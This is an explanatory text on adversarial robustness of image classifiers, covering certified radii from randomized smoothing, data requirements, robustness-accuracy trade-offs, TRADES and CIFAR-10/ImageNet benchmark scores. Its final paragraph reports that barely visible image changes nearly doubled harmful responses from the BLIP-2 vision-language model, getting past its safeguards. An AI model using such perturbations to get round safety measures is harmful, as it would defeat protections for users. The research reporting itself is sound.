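This formula is the same as Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error, since $\Phi^{-1}(p) = -\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$. They had to assume a flat boundary to predict the errors of the base classifier $f$. Here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the result holds for any $f$, but it guarantees the robustness of only the smoothed classifier $g$.

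Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and $f$ assigns class A to 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies. If $p$ were exactly 0.99, the radius would be $0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$. But 0.99 is only a sample estimate. Hoeffding's inequality shows with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.971, which gives a radius of 0.48, just below the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound on $p$ and a radius of about 0.55.

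Even if all 10,000 copies agreed, this sample could not certify a radius above about 0.80 at the same confidence. More noise increases the radius for a given $p$ but makes the images harder to classify. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ typically has a length of 14 on a CIFAR-10 image, about 28 times the budget, so the base classifier usually has to be trained on noisy images. By the Hoeffding calculation, doubling $\sigma$ increases the radius in this example only if $f$ still recognises at least 85% of the noisier copies.

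### More examples for the same accuracy

Adversarial training can bring a network's robust training error close to zero and still leave a large robust test error. In the 2018 paper *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against L∞ attacks. It classified the attacked training images almost perfectly, but only 47% of the attacked test images correctly. It scored 87% on unmodified test images, so most of the overfitting concerned robustness. On MNIST, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was small, with a robust test accuracy of around 90%.

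They explain this with two normally distributed classes in $d$ dimensions, with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$ and the same spread in every direction. When the spread is of order $d^{1/4}$ and the entries of $\theta$ have size around 1, a single labelled example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier. To learn a classifier that withstands L∞ changes of size $\varepsilon$, any method needs at least order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, and order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough. The lower bound holds even if the attacker uses one fixed perturbation for each class.

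A calculation shows the effect. Suppose $d = 3{,}072$, every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the standard deviation is 3.72. Suppose also that the weights are the average of $y_i x_i$ over the training examples.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when every value can change by 0.5 | Average L2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | about 2% | 14 |
| 4 | above 99.99% | about 86% | 26 |
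| 10 | above 99.99% | 99.98% | 36 |
| unlimited | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | 55 |

With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. This noise averages out over thousands of input values in an ordinary score, but an attacker can exploit every wrong weight at once. Schmidt and colleagues prove their theorems only for L∞ attacks and leave L2 to future work. The last column suggests that extra data also help against L2 attacks in this problem, as the boundary moves farther away.

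More training data can't remove all of the damage. In Peng and Yang's analysis of regression on a smooth function, the lowest worst-case risk that any method can guarantee is, up to constants, the usual risk plus a term for the attack. The usual risk shrinks as the number of training examples $n$ grows, but the attack term doesn't. Below a certain attack size, the usual risk dominates and the attack hardly matters. For functions of one variable with a bounded slope, this threshold shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so a thousand times more data makes it ten times smaller.

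Networks can also lose robustness if training goes on too long. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images falls while the loss on attacked training images keeps decreasing. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) lists early stopping among the remedies. A common way to do this is to set aside 1,024 training images, attack them after every pass through the data, and keep the version of the network that performs best on them.

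Another remedy is to generate more training images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues used 50 million images generated by a diffusion model and trained without early stopping. When they trained a network against L∞ attacks with only the original CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy was 77.2% and accuracy under PGD was 56.9%. With 90% generated images, the same network reached 94.4% and 73.8%. They still used weight decay, so in practice adversarial training supplements this form of regularisation rather than replacing it.

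### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues argued that a model may have to give up clean accuracy to become robust. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) reports that Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no linear classifier has both low ordinary risk and low robust risk.

Here is an example of such a conflict. One feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Another 784 features are independent and normal, with standard deviation 1 and mean $0.071$ for one class and $-0.071$ for the other. The attacker can change every feature by 0.143. The best classifier on unmodified inputs combines all the features and is 99.2% accurate, but the attack reduces its accuracy to 9.8%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

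A more complicated classifier can't avoid this conflict. After the attack, the 784 weak features of an input have exactly the distribution of the other class. An attacked input whose first feature is right therefore looks the same as an unmodified input from the other class whose first feature is wrong, so any classifier that classifies one correctly must misclassify the other. Attacked inputs of this kind are 19 times as common as the unmodified inputs they resemble.

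This perturbation has an L2 length of 4, as large as the distance between the class means in the weak features. The two-feature example has a similar conflict at a budget of 0.2. Both examples count errors by the original label.

Nakkiran's reply to Tsipras and colleagues was that the fault may lie with the simplicity of the classifier. As Morris and colleagues summarise it, he found a problem in which every linear classifier satisfies

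$$\text{robust risk} + (\text{risk})^\gamma \ge 1$$

for some $\gamma > 0$, so that a very accurate linear classifier must be very fragile, although a more complex classifier need not be.

A more complex classifier can help when the weak features are binary instead of normal. Suppose there are only 784 features, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and agreeing with the label 53.6% of the time. Averaging them gives an accuracy of 97.7%, but changing each by 0.143 lowers it to about 2%. A classifier that first rounds each feature to $+1$ or $-1$ is unaffected by changes smaller than 1, so its accuracy stays at 97.7%. Schmidt and colleagues prove a similar result and confirm the benefit of rounding on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Rounding works here because the inputs lie far from the rounding threshold, which isn't true of most values in a colour photograph.

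Morris and colleagues bound how far robust training moves the decision boundary when the classifier can have any shape. Within any bounded region, the distance between the boundary of the classifier with the lowest robust risk and the Bayes optimal boundary is at most of order $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. The theorem assumes that the two classes' densities cross at a clear angle along the Bayes boundary, which rules out wide regions where the classes are almost equally likely.

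For example, suppose that 80% of inputs come from a normal distribution with mean $-1$, and 20% from one with mean $1$, both with standard deviation 1. The most accurate boundary is at 0.69. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.2, the boundary with the lowest worst-case error is at 0.87. Moving the boundary there raises the clean error rate only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because error changes slowly near its minimum.

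A small shift of the boundary can do much more harm if many inputs lie close to it, as in the two-feature example. The constants in the theorem can also grow with the number of input variables, $d$. For a finite training set, the proof requires more than $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples, which is $10^{15}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten variables.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) shows that trade-offs between ordinary and worst-case risk can persist even with unlimited data when the attacker has a limited transport distance. It reports one exception, for linear classifiers of two normally distributed classes when the attacker's distance is based on the L2 norm.

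This exception is easy to understand when the data vary equally in all directions, because the nearest-centroid direction is then the most accurate and also gives the largest distances to the boundary. The conclusion doesn't extend to ordinary L2 distance when the variances are unequal. In the two-feature example, an attacker who may move inputs by a root-mean-square distance of 0.2 can make the most accurate classifier wrong on every input, but the classifier with $\lambda = 1$ remains right on about 62%.

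In practice, trainers can adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, minimises

$$\text{loss}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\bigl(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\bigr)$$

averaged over the training set, where $D$ measures how much the prediction changes. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to stability. Wu and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6 in training against L∞ attacks. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, but robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3% and was highest at $\beta = 3$. Past that point, the extra weight on stability lowered both.

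### Scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows how results on CIFAR-10 have changed for L2 perturbations of up to 0.5. All robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues measured the result in the last row themselves and presented it at a conference in 2025. The other results come from the *RobustBench* ranking.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
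| Normal | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 90.83% | 69.24% |
| Adversarial, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.90% | 74.50% |
| Adversarial with extra images, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 94.74% | 80.53% |
| Adversarial with generated images, 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.16% | 83.68% |
| Adversarial with generated images, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| Adversarial with generated images, 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 97.00% | 86.06% |

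WideResNets are convolutional networks. ViT-L/2 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. AutoAttack still found perturbations within the budget that made ViT-L/2 misclassify about 11% of the test images it otherwise classified correctly.

The 2023 WideResNet-28-10 has slightly higher clean accuracy than the normally trained network of the same design, but it was also trained on generated images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with normally trained ones of the same or similar design. In the L∞ category on CIFAR-10, every robust network had lower clean accuracy than its counterpart, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points where the designs matched exactly. *VanillaBench* describes L2 on CIFAR-10 as the only category in which some robust models match or beat the clean accuracy of its reference model. But it lists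 the reference model's clean accuracy as 99.44%, which no network in the table reaches, so this part of the comparison is hard to interpret.

*RobustBench* ranks ImageNet models only for L∞ attacks, which here can change each value by up to 4 brightness steps. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the L2 length of such a change can reach 6.1, about twice the L2 budget of 3 used elsewhere. The highest-ranked model, a Swin-L transformer from a December 2023 paper, has a clean accuracy of 78.62% and a robust accuracy of 59.68% under AutoAttack. A normally trained ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.52% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The best robust accuracy from 2019 in the ranking is 29.22%.

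*VanillaBench* gives a higher top score for ImageNet, 64%, under the same limit and attack suite. Its top score for CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks is also 64%, but the top score in *RobustBench* is 73.71%, so the two benchmarks probably include different models or test images.

### What larger models and more data add

Some entries in the CIFAR-10 ranking differ in only one respect. In 2020, one group trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra images. The extra images raised robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 by 6 percentage points and clean accuracy by almost 4. In 2021, another group trained networks of different sizes with the same method and the same generated images. Robust accuracy was 75.9% for a ResNet-18, 78.8% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 80.4% for a WideResNet-70-16. Clean accuracy also rose with network size.

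More recent gains have required more computation. Under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer reached 71.3% robust accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data. A larger transformer reached 72.2% after the same number of passes, and the smaller one reached 72.5% when trained three times as long. After 10,000 passes, the larger transformer reached 75.0%, about 21 points below its clean accuracy of 95.8%. A convolutional network that another group trained on 300 million generated images in 2024 has a similar gap, with 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy.

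Scaling up ordinary training differs from scaling up adversarial training, because the training images contain no attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On ImageNet photographs with common corruptions, results for the smallest and largest training sets overlap widely, so the number of images alone doesn't predict robustness. Corruptions are also much easier to withstand than perturbations chosen to fool a particular model.

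Small image changes can also affect models that answer in text. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* that barely visible changes to an image nearly doubled the number of harmful responses from BLIP-2, a model that takes both images and text. BLIP-2 is small compared with the leading vision-language models of 2026, so this result doesn't establish how sensitive those models are.
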